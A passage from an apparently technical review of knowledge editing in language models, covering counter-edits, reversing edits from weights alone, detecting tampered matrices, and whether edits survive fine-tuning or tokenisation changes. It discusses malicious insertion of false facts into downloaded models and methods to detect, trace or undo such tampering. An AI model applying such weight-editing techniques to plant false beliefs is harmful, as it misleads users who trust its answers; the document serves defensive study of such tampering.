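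The neighbourhood scores look much better. MEMIT's 83.5% equals the unedited score, and both methods brought GPT-2 XL to 78.4%, close to the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured for the unedited model. But all the neighbourhood prompts share the original object, so a counter-edit that makes "French" more likely for Danielle Darrieux raises the score if it also makes "French" more likely for Montesquieu, another French speaker.

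Fine-tuning shows how large this effect could be. The first round cut the neighbourhood score to 10.2%, and the second raised it to 99.3%, almost 16 points above the unedited model's score. Restoring the original behaviour would only have returned the score to the unedited level. The first round probably made the edited object more likely for nearly every similar subject, and the second probably did the same for the original object. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test the model on speakers of Italian or Polish, for whom a spillover of "French" would be an error.

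MEMIT spills over far less, so its neighbourhood score may reflect a real recovery. The same score could also arise if damage left by the edit and a small spillover from the counter-edit cancelled out. Telling these apart would require comparing the answers before and after on prompts with many different true objects. Caddeo and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence between the models' predictions in future work.

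The experiment also covers only the easiest case. Each counter-edit came straight after the edit it was meant to reverse, and there were no other edits to preserve. The models, GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), are small by current standards. Nobody has shown that counter-edits work as well on a current model after a batch of 10,000 edits.

### Questions with several right answers

An earlier paper, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), did compare the twice-edited model with the original. The researchers used questions with several right answers, such as which awards the journalist Uri Avnery received. They replaced one right answer with a wrong one, edited it back, and checked the effect on the other right answers, which neither edit mentioned.

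With MEMIT on GPT-J, more than 99% of the edits succeeded. But among the other correct answers, 57% of those close in meaning to the restored answer ended up less probable than in the original model, as did 72% of the rest. The figures were 67% and 79% for ROME, and 96% and 97% for fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues describe the damage as potentially irreversible, but this measure exaggerates it. It counts any fall in probability, however small, so a random disturbance that was equally likely to raise or lower each answer's probability would score about 50%. MEMIT's scores on GPT-2 XL, 50% and 53%, are close to that. The 72% on GPT-J is better evidence that the counter-edit makes the restored answer more likely and the others less likely.

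Li and colleagues' remedy is to restore three right answers together. On GPT-J this cut the two MEMIT figures to 2% and 4%, although the edits succeeded less often (94% and 80% of the time). Figures so far below 50% mean that nearly all the other right answers had become more probable than they originally were. The relative probabilities of the right answers moved closer to the original ones. Li and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and measured the difference with a symmetric relative of KL divergence, which fell by 67% and 80%. This measure does not change when all the right answers become more probable by the same factor. The remedy therefore partly restored the balance between the answers but raised their overall probability too far, much as the counter-edits on CounterFact did.

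The same paper tested whether a second edit removes the answer from the first. The researchers edited a fact and then changed it to a third answer. With ROME, the second edit cut the probability of the first edited answer by 94% in GPT-J and 97% in GPT-2 XL. With MEMIT, it cut that probability by 89% in GPT-J but only 32% in GPT-2 XL. This fits the formulas, since ROME makes the full requested change and MEMIT makes only part of it. However, MEMIT's edits to GPT-2 XL were weak in general.

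A counter-edit must also have the same subject as the original edit. Li and colleagues first changed Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, then changed Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Logically, the second edit ends the marriage that the first one created. But with MEMIT on GPT-J, the probability of the first edit's answer rose by about 1% on average after edits like the second.

### Changing the same facts back and forth

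Facts may change more than once. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made three rounds of 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using facts from zsRE. The first round replaced the model's own answers with correct ones, the second replaced the correct answers with false ones, and the third restored the correct answers.

Multiple-choice questions tested the edits by offering the model's original answer alongside the new one. This is harder than completing a sentence because both answers appear in the question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer installed by the latest round of editing. RLEdit and UltraEdit are the gradient-based editors that use lifelong normalisation.

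| Method | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The unedited model chose the correct answer 33.7% of the time, so RLEdit and UltraEdit achieved little even in the first round. AlphaEdit clearly worked, but its third round recovered much less than its first had achieved, even though both rounds had the same target answers. In the second round, the model went back to its original answer on many questions. For those facts, the new edit had weakened the previous one without replacing it.

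Gu and colleagues conclude that repeated edits leave residues that permanently make the model's knowledge less reversible. AlphaEdit's formula suggests a more specific cause for that method. AlphaEdit protects the keys of all earlier edits, and by the third round it has already edited each key twice. In the two-number example with earlier keys protected, the first edit achieves 80% of *r*, but after a counter-edit, a second attempt at *r* achieves only 62%. If this is what happened, part of the loss comes from the protection, and removing the old keys before editing the same facts again would reduce the loss.

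The experiment cannot separate this from the general damage caused by repeated editing, because the model had received 3,000 edits by the third round and the paper includes no comparison with 3,000 edits to different facts. The evidence also does not support the word "permanently", because Gu and colleagues did not try to restore the original weights or subtract the updates, either of which would have removed the residues.

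Zhang and colleagues built OneEdit, which saves its updates, partly to avoid such residues. Without a record of the edits, counter-edits may also damage facts that someone wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* found that re-editing was more likely to damage the remaining edits, particularly when it reversed many facts or the same subjects came up repeatedly.

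## Reversing edits from the edited weights alone

Suppose someone downloads a language model and suspects that a stranger has edited false facts into it, but has neither the original weights nor a list of the edits. A counter-edit is little help, because it requires knowing which facts changed and what the model answered before the edits. That leaves only blind reversal, which works from the edited weights alone.

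In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a way to reverse some edits using only the edited weights. An update has to be strong to make the model favor a new answer, so it often stands out from the rest of the weight matrix.

### Dropping the strongest pieces

A ROME update is a rank-one matrix. If it is much stronger than anything in the original matrix, the strongest piece in the edited matrix's singular value decomposition will be almost identical to it. Youssef and colleagues therefore drop the *k* strongest pieces and put the rest back into the model:

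$$W_{\text{reversed}} = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Here σ is a piece's singular value, and *u* and *v* are its output and input directions.

Suppose the original matrix multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 1, and an edit adds 9 to the second. The singular values are now 10 and 2. Dropping the component with the largest singular value removes the edit, but it also removes the original 1. If the edit had added only 0.5, the singular values would be 2 and 1.5, and dropping the largest component would destroy original knowledge and leave the edit in place.

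Real edits fit this pattern more closely in some models than in others. ROME updates to GPT-2 XL had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the strongest piece of the edited matrix. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the strongest piece and 0.45 for the next. In Llama 3 8B, it was at most 0.37 for any piece because the update was spread over several.

### Results for single edits

The researchers measure *reversal accuracy*, the share of edited prompts on which the model's next token again matches the original model's. They also measure *editing accuracy*, the share on which the model still gives the edited object, so lower is better. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because the model can also give a third answer. For example, GPT-2 XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, and an edit moved it to Venezuela. After the reversal, the model placed it in Mexico.

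The table shows the results for 310 CounterFact facts, each edited separately with ROME. The researchers tried every *k* up to 15.

| Model | Reversal accuracy at *k* = 1 (%) | Best reversal accuracy (%) | Best *k* | Editing accuracy at best *k* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

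In GPT-J, nearly all the edits disappeared, but about 18% of the prompts ended up with a third answer. In Qwen2.5, a quarter of the edits survived. Results for r-ROME were almost the same.

Reversal accuracy has one advantage over the scores in the counter-edit experiments: it compares the model's output with its output before the edits, whether or not that was true. But it checks only the first token, and many prompts don't lead straight to a fact. GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after the reversal with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". The scores therefore overstate how many old facts came back.

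They also assume that the defender picks a good *k*. The researchers found the best values by comparing the model's answers with the original answers, which a real defender does not have. The choice hardly matters for ROME, because accuracy levels off as *k* grows, but it matters a great deal for MEND. For MEND edits to GPT-J, dropping one piece from each edited matrix gave a reversal accuracy of 71%, while dropping two gave 11%.

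### Why mass edits are harder

MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed five matrices in these tests, so Youssef and colleagues dropped the top *k* pieces from each. They tested single edits, 1,000 edits in one batch, and 1,000 edits in ten successive batches of 100. The table gives the best reversal accuracy, with the *k* that achieved it in brackets. A dash means they did not report that combination.

| Method and model | One edit | One batch of 1,000 | Ten batches of 100 |
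|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

Going from one MEMIT edit to a batch of 1,000 lowered the accuracy by only about 8 points in Mistral and Qwen2.5, but it required dropping far more pieces. The best result for the Qwen2.5 batch came from dropping the strongest 30% of the pieces. Each edited matrix has 1,600 pieces in GPT-2 XL, 3,584 in Qwen2.5 and 4,096 in the other models.

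The MEMIT formula explains much of this. An update for 1,000 facts can have a rank of 1,000, so no small group of pieces can contain all of it. MEMIT also divides each change among several layers, which weakens the change to any one matrix. Some of the update is therefore in pieces no stronger than those of the original matrix, like the edit of 0.5 in the example above.

AlphaEdit hides even a single edit this way. Reversing one in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 pieces, more than half of each matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which they think makes the edit less pronounced. Having to remove so much of the matrix for one edit could also explain why the reversal results for AlphaEdit barely change between one edit and 1,000.

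It is unclear how many failures come from surviving edits and how many from damage done by dropping so many pieces. Making equally large cuts to an unedited model and counting how many of its answers change would help separate the two, but the paper does not include this test.

### How much of the old behaviour returns

For ROME, the researchers also compared the models' full next-token predictions on the edited prompts. The table shows the average KL divergence from the original model.

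| Model | After the edit | After dropping 15 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6.04 | 0.009 |
| GPT-J | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.99 | 1.53 |

GPT-2 XL's predictions returned almost exactly to what they were before editing. Qwen2.5's results for individual facts vary widely around the average, as one would expect when a quarter of the edits survive. All these prompts concern edited facts, so the figures don't measure the rest of the model's behaviour.

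To check whether dropping pieces harms the model's general abilities, Youssef and colleagues ran Llama 3 on six tests, including grammar, sentiment and general knowledge. The edited model did about as well after they dropped 15 pieces as it had before. But 15 pieces are only 0.4% of one matrix, and they did not repeat the tests for MEMIT or AlphaEdit, where the method drops hundreds of pieces from each of five matrices. That could be much more harmful, because Zhang and colleagues found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the strongest singular directions.

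### Identifying an edit from the weights

Dropping pieces can also help show whether someone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues gave models the openings of 100 Wikipedia passages, dropped between 0 and 15 pieces, and counted the different continuations. GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. A defender would still need to know the model's normal count.

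Another method, EditScope, is meant to identify the object that an edit installed. The researchers inserted an edited matrix into the model and always gave the model the same five meaningless tokens. They then trained other weights in the model to output the installed object. Only the matrix differed between training examples, so the model had to learn to read the object from it. They trained on 600 edited matrices and tested on new ones.

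For ROME edits, EditScope named the right object 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. It was nearly as accurate on kinds of relation absent from its training. For MEMIT, accuracy was 91% in Qwen2.5 but 66% in Mistral. For AlphaEdit, it was only 2% in GPT-2 XL and 3% in Llama 3. According to the researchers, ROME and MEMIT leave a clear trace because they make the new object excessively likely, and AlphaEdit does not.

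These tests were easier than a real investigation. Each matrix contained one edited fact, whereas a mass edit changes thousands. The training examples were also made by editing the original matrix, which a defender does not have. A defender would have to make them by editing the tampered matrix instead, and the researchers did not test whether EditScope still works with those examples.

Knowing the object does not reveal the fact, since "English" could be anyone's edited mother tongue. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the relation, but neither it nor the method for recovering the object identifies the subject. The classifier chose the correct one of 30 relations 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% by chance.

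Finding the subject is much easier for someone who has both the original and the edited weights, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, demonstrated. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives the update Δ, whose rank normally equals the number of edits in a MEMIT batch. Rearranging the MEMIT formula then gives

$$\Delta C_0 = R\,(I + K^T C_0^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T$$

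so every row of ΔC₀ is a combination of the edited keys. In an earlier example, C₀ had 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and an edit to the key (1, 1) produced an update of roughly *r*(0.05, 0.47). Multiplying this by C₀ gives about *r*(0.47, 0.47), which points in the direction of the edited key.

Sun and colleagues then run a list of candidate names through the original model and pick the ones whose keys fit best. This method found over 99% of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B Instruct on CounterFact, though the list has to include the right names. To find the relation, they look for the prompt on which the edited model is much more certain than the original.

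They present this as a privacy risk. If a company edits a person's phone number out of a model, anyone with both the original and edited models can work out whose number it was. They also propose adding decoys to the update as a defence, so that the update's keys point to the wrong subjects.

This does not help with blind reversal, because someone with only the edited weights cannot calculate Δ, and the edited keys stay mixed with everything else in the matrix.

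### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole pieces of the edited weights removes useful edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues try to remove only chosen edits. Their method needs the subject and relation of each fact being reversed, but not its original answer or any information about the other edits.

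This list has to come from a method that detects edits. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a small classifier that can detect ROME and MEMIT edits from a model's outputs and internal representations. Jiang and colleagues supplied the correct list, so their results do not account for detection errors.

They suspected that each edit affects only some entries of the strongest singular vectors, so those entries could be weakened without changing the rest. Their method takes the 256 strongest pairs of input and output singular vectors from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, or 512 pairs in larger models. It multiplies each entry of these vectors by its own *gate*, a number between 0 and 1. For Llama 3, this means about 9.4 million gates per matrix.

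After applying the gates, the method stretches each vector back to its original length. For example, gates of 0.5 and 1 turn the vector (0.8, 0.6) into (0.4, 0.6), which is then stretched to about (0.55, 0.83), making the second entry larger than it was originally. The stretching compensates for the overall weakening, which would otherwise also weaken the edits worth keeping.

Gradient descent sets the gates by minimising

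$$L = \lambda_{ref}\, D(P_{ref}\,\|\,P_{rev}) + \lambda_{int}\, \|\text{change at other tokens}\|^2$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the predictions of a reference model and the model under repair, measured on the facts to reverse. Since the original model is unavailable, the reference is the edited model with the 256 or 512 strongest pieces removed. The second term penalises changes to the edited layer's output at every token except the last one of the subject, where direct edits take effect. Without this penalty, the method destroyed most of the edits it should have kept. In a test with ROME on Llama 3, the share of facts to be kept whose answers stayed the same fell from 84% to 30%.

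The gates somewhat resemble the mask over edited weights that Holmov and colleagues trained. Unlike the gates, which target particular facts, that mask undoes many different edits at once.

### Results with 100 edits

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them together. They counted how often the model's next token matched the original model's for reversed facts and the edited model's for kept facts. Their baseline was re-editing, a form of counter-edit that uses AlphaEdit to push the chosen facts towards the reference model's predictions.

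The table shows results for MEMIT edits from CounterFact. Each cell gives the percentage agreement on reversed facts, then on kept facts.

| Model | No reversal | All top pieces dropped | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 47 / 100 | 83 / 48 | 79 / 90 | 82 / 84 |
| GPT-J | 35 / 100 | 40 / 18 | 41 / 94 | 40 / 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 / 100 | 63 / 25 | 65 / 84 | 62 / 70 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 / 100 | 60 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 59 / 55 |
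| Llama 3 8B | 21 / 100 | 61 / 24 | 59 / 77 | 59 / 55 |

The gates worked well on GPT-2 XL, but on Llama 3 they recovered the old token for only 59% of the reversed facts and changed the answers to almost half of the facts they should have kept. The GPT-2 XL figure also overstates the gates' effect, because these tests used rephrased prompts, on which 47% of the edited model's answers already matched the original model's before any reversal.

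On reversed facts, the gates end up close to the reference model, as expected from a method that imitates it. A bad reference therefore limits the result. In GPT-J, for example, dropping all the top pieces recovered only 40% of the old tokens.

Re-editing preserved more of the other edits on all five models. The evidence for Jiang and colleagues' warning about damage from re-editing comes mainly from the zsRE dataset, where the gates preserved 85% of the kept answers in Mistral after MEMIT edits, compared with 56% for re-editing. In Llama 3, the gates preserved 49% and re-editing preserved 47%.

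The choice of editor also affects how well re-editing works. Using MEMIT instead of AlphaEdit to reverse the MEMIT edits from CounterFact lowered agreement on reversed facts from 65% to 29% in Mistral and from 59% to 10% in Llama 3.

Reversing one fact at a time usually did less damage. In Llama 2, the gates then preserved 82% of the other answers instead of 55%, and re-editing preserved 98%. But in GPT-J, the gates still preserved only 60%.

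The method trains its gates on rephrased prompts too, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the exact wording of the original edits. For ROME edits from CounterFact, agreement on reversed facts was only 59% in GPT-2 XL, 49% in Mistral and 46% in Llama 3, compared with 96%, 84% and 76% on the rephrased prompts. The edited models had scored between 0% and 5% on the original wording, so the gates did weaken the edits, but a model that seems repaired on rephrased prompts may still fail on the original wording.

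### Results with 1,000 edits

In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 edits and reversed 50. The table again gives the percentage agreement on rephrased CounterFact prompts, first for reversed facts and then for kept facts.

| Model and editing method | All top pieces dropped | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 82 / 21 | 73 / 74 | 79 / 61 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 82 / 29 | 79 / 89 | 80 / 76 |
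| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 63 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 30 / 28 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 56 / 24 | 62 / 56 | 55 / 44 |

Selective reversal still partly worked on GPT-2 XL, but both selective methods failed on Llama 3 with MEMIT. Re-editing had practically no effect, so it preserved every other edit. The gates reversed 30% of the chosen facts, and only 5% on the original wording, while losing most of the other edits. Dropping all the top pieces recovered 63% of the old tokens but also removed every edit worth keeping.

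Jiang and colleagues suggest that individual edits become entangled as their number grows, especially when MEMIT spreads them over several layers. The Llama 3 model may also have been damaged before the reversal began. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, its KL divergence from the original model on the facts chosen for reversal was 17.0, compared with 3.8 after 100 edits. If the edits had already broken the model, the failed reversal shows little about whether one can separate edits in a model that still works.

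## Whether the old fact is erased or only suppressed

Blind reversal can restore a model's original answer without being given that answer. When Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest components of an edited matrix, GPT-2 XL returned to its original next token after most single ROME edits, so the edited weights must still have held some information about the old facts. An edit could either overwrite the stored fact or leave it in the network and add a signal strong enough to override it.

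If an edit overwrites the old fact, restoring the old answer requires information from outside the model, and disturbing the edit should produce more or less arbitrary wrong answers. If the edit only suppresses the fact, weakening the signal it added should bring the old answer back, even if the person weakening it doesn't know that answer.

The arithmetic of a direct edit looks like suppression, because the original matrix stays in the sum:

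$$(W+\Delta)k = Wk + \Delta k$$

Within one matrix, the distinction between erasing a fact and suppressing it means little. The edit is added to the old weights, and the sum alone doesn't show what they were, just as you can't tell from an 8 that it was made by adding 5 to 3. The old fact can survive only if the model can also reach it some other way. Other layers may supply it, which fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that MEMIT can change facts that tracing places outside the edited layers.

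Another possibility is that a different input produces a different key. In the earlier two-number example, the update *r*(0.4, 0) produced 80% of the change *r* for the edited key (2, 0). An unusual version of the same prompt might produce the key (0.5, 1.9), which would get only 20% of the change. If the model still recognises the subject from that key, it may give the old answer.

### One mask for many edits

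Holmov and colleagues tested the suppression account by looking for weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a single mask on many edits at once, with a zero or a one for every weight in an edited matrix. A one keeps the weight, and a zero deletes it, including the part that came from pretraining. The mask was trained to make the model prefer the original objects, stay close to the original model's predictions and lose few weights.

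For MEMIT, 1,000 CounterFact facts were edited in one batch, and the mask was trained on the last edited layer only. The mask was then tested on a model with 1,000 different edits.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights deleted from the layer (%) | 4.5 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Old object preferred, training edits (%) | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| Old object preferred, new edits (%) | 74 | 78 | 70 |
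| Top token matches the original model's, new edits (%) | 78 | 65 | 60 |
| Perplexity of the original model | 17.8 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Perplexity after editing | 17.9 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| Perplexity with the mask | 19.0 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

A mask trained on ROME edits also worked on ten kinds of relation absent from its training. It restored the preference for the old object in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2, whereas without the mask the edited models preferred the old object at most 7% of the time. Because the mask was not trained on these relations, it cannot have memorised the old answers, so the result is good evidence that much of the old knowledge survives.

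This is weaker evidence that the old behaviour returns, because the object the model prefers may not be its top answer. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the top token differed from the original model's on more than a third of the new edits. The mask also did not reverse the small rise in perplexity that MEMIT had caused, and in two of the models it clearly raised perplexity further.

The mask did better with ROME edits that had caused GPT-2 XL to collapse. In the worst case, it lowered perplexity from about 22 million to 55, which is still three times the original model's perplexity. Caddeo and colleagues' counter-edits did not repair collapsed models.

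The mask has limited use as a repair tool because training it requires the original answers and the original model's outputs, and anyone who can still run the original model can go back to using it. The mask is mainly useful as evidence about how edits work.

Only 18% of the weights the mask deleted were among those ROME had changed most, so the mask does not work mainly by removing the largest changes. Holmov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, setting the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero without any training. Deleting about 40% of the weights this way in GPT-2 XL made the model prefer the old object for roughly 90% of the facts. Since the model can still prefer the old object after so much damage to the edited matrix, that preference probably depends largely on other parts of the network.

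### Overattention

Holmov and colleagues propose that edits work through overattention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's last token. Attention in later layers carries this signal to the end of the prompt, where it outweighs the old answer. The same excessive attention causes attention drift, but they argue that edits depend on it and don't just produce it as a side effect.

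To test this, they measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 35 times as much to the new answer as it had originally added to the old one. Later attention layers also added much more than usual, while later MLP layers behaved roughly as they had before the edit. MEMIT made smaller changes in each layer, but the contribution from attention again rose sharply in later layers. The mask removed most of this extra contribution.

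The edits had a large effect on GPT-2 XL's final answer. The original model gave the old object an average probability of about 5%, and the edited model gave the new object 61% after MEMIT and 87% after ROME. In Llama 3.2, the edits changed which of the two objects was more likely, but both had average probabilities below 0.02%.

Holmov and colleagues then left the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They did not run this test with MEMIT. They conclude that edits need the mechanism that the mask blocks, but 38% of the edits still worked, so ROME can sometimes do without it. The researchers had also trained the mask specifically to make edits fail. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall came from deleting a tenth of the weights.

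### Recovery with a trained prefix

If the old fact is still in the network, a suitable input might bring it out without any change to the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short prefix to put before the prompt. Like the mask, the prefix is the same for every fact, and training it requires the old answers and the original model's predictions. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others.

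With a trained prefix of vectors that do not correspond to words, the edited model's top token matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts across three models and five editing methods. For MEMIT, the match rate was 79% in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and 84% in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the rates for AlphaEdit were slightly higher. A prefix trained on one editing method usually worked almost as well on the others. Prefixes made of ordinary text recovered 49%.

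The prefix appears to work partly by changing the keys. Baser and colleagues measured the length of Δ*k*, the vector that the MEMIT update adds at the subject's last token. The prefix reduced its total length over the edited layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, as the formula predicts if the new key overlaps less with the edited one. But the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not always enough to recover the old fact.

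The same prefixes also improved unedited models, raising the average share of facts they completed correctly from 36% to 55%. Part of the recovery may therefore come from the prefixes making correct answers more likely in general, rather than from undoing the edit. In the edited models, the old answer became more probable than it had been before the edit. The prefixes also raised perplexity on other text, by 74% in GPT-2 XL and 97% in GPT-J, but by only 7% in Llama 3.

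Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the stored fact is intact. But a prefix trained on other facts contains no information about which sport a particular athlete plays, so when the model gives the right sport, the link between the athlete and the sport almost certainly comes from the weights.

### Old answers that return without training

Some of the same researchers found that old answers can come back just because the prompt is split into tokens in an unusual way. A tokeniser normally uses one standard split, but the same letters can form other sequences of tokens. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested such alternatives on five models after five kinds of edit and one method for removing facts. On average, 38.6% of the alternative tokenisations still produced the old answer.

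On questions about real authors, Llama 3 answered correctly for only 70.1% of the alternative tokenisations before editing, since unusual tokens make any question harder. After editing with MEMIT, it still gave the old answer for 43.8% of them, the new answer for about 30%, and neither for 26.5%. An edit that works on an ordinary prompt can therefore fail on many other tokenisations of the same text.

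This is some of the clearest evidence for suppression, because the prompts did not contain the old answer and nobody had trained the model or the input to produce it. Baser and colleagues could close some of these gaps by including the alternative tokenisations in further edits, but this changed more of the neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning suppressed the old answers more thoroughly than direct editing, but its ripple effects were about five times as large. A narrow edit changes fewer other facts partly because it leaves the model with other ways to retrieve the old one.

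Ordinary text in the prompt can also make an edited model revert to the old answer. In an example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly named Donald Trump as president after an edit, then went back to Joe Biden when the prompt began by asking whether Biden was president. The researchers tried three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, a short encyclopaedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. The model reverted in 37% to 53% of the test cases after MEMIT edits and in 35% to 73% after AlphaEdit.

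These figures do not measure how often edits revert in normal use, because the test set included only cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Every opening text also contained the old answer, so the model may have copied it instead of recalling it.

Xie and colleagues traced the reversion to certain attention heads in late layers. When they switched these heads off in Llama 3 after MEMIT edits, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 37%, while the new answer's rose only from 16% to 18%. The heads clearly make the old answer more likely, but they could be copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it. In the early layers, the old answer consistently ranked below the new one at the subject's last token, which also suggests that the old answer arrives later through attention. A test with opening texts that mention a third answer would help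 distinguish copying from recall.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

People often fine-tune the models they download, which offers another way to test whether an edit erases the old fact or only suppresses it. If the edit only suppresses the fact, unrelated training that weakens the edit should let the fact resurface. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models and then trained them on commonsense reasoning questions. The table shows efficacy for 1,000 zsRE edits, in per cent. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, adjusts all the original weights.

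| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Averaged over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 zsRE edits, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the editing success, while LoRA and a variant called DoRA removed 29% to 30%. The difference comes mostly from Llama 2, where full fine-tuning removed 74%. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning removed less than 5%, far less than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning therefore does not always remove more than LoRA, although one would expect it to, because it can change the edited matrices in any direction and LoRA can add only a low-rank change.

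The subject of the training data also affects how well edits last. The efficacy of 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J was 90% after DoRA training on commonsense questions, but 76% after DoRA training on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning, especially when there were many edits. With 10,000 zsRE edits in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's efficacy from 90% to 50% and MEMIT's from 97% to 67%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile because it stores them in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly depends on, so fine-tuning can overwrite them with little effect on the model's answers to the training questions.

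This explanation is incomplete. Plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys that the training text produces, so it barely changes the weights along directions the text hardly uses. LoRA and the optimisers used in practice do not follow this rule exactly, but the rule still weakens the argument.

Another possible cause is that AlphaEdit relies on small components of the key, and changes elsewhere in the network could easily disturb them. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, and efficacy on 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell from nearly 100% to 60%. Since the edited matrices had not changed, the edits must have failed because the network around them had.

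Cheng and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning some of the layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. This claim needs checking because it relies on a figure of 91% efficacy after training every layer, while the paper's main results give 49% to 57% for what appears to be the same setting.

Fine-tuning occasionally made edits work better. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised efficacy from 77.9% to 81.2%. In one case, an edited model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but after fine-tuning it gave the intended "English". Cheng and colleagues think edits in a batch can block one another, so erasing one lets another take effect. Training on question sets may also have simply taught the model to give the right kind of answer, in this case a language.

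### What replaces a faded edit

The old answer rarely returns when an edit fades, although simple suppression predicts that it would. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well and compared them with 100 unedited facts it also knew well. The edits lowered accuracy on the unedited facts to around 80%. Later fine-tuning hardly changed that figure, but it removed many of the edits.

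The same contrast appeared in Llama 3 8B after instruction training. Only 37% of ROME edits survived, compared with 82% of the unedited facts. Edits made with MALMEN, the successor to MEND, survived about as well as unedited facts. Low probability does not explain why ROME's edits failed, because in GPT-2 XL, ROME had raised the probability of the new answers above 99%, while the answers to unedited facts averaged about 60%.

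Wen and Zhang then followed the ROME edits during fine-tuning on ordinary web text. As the new answer became less likely, a third answer of the same kind usually took its place. One prompt asked who had developed Windows Mobile 6.5:

| Stage | Most likely answer | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft (26%) | Nokia (20%) |
| After the edit | Apple (99%) | Nokia (0.4%) |
| After 0.4 passes through the training text | Apple (30%) | Intel (18%) |
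| After two passes | Intel (25%) | Nokia (15%) |

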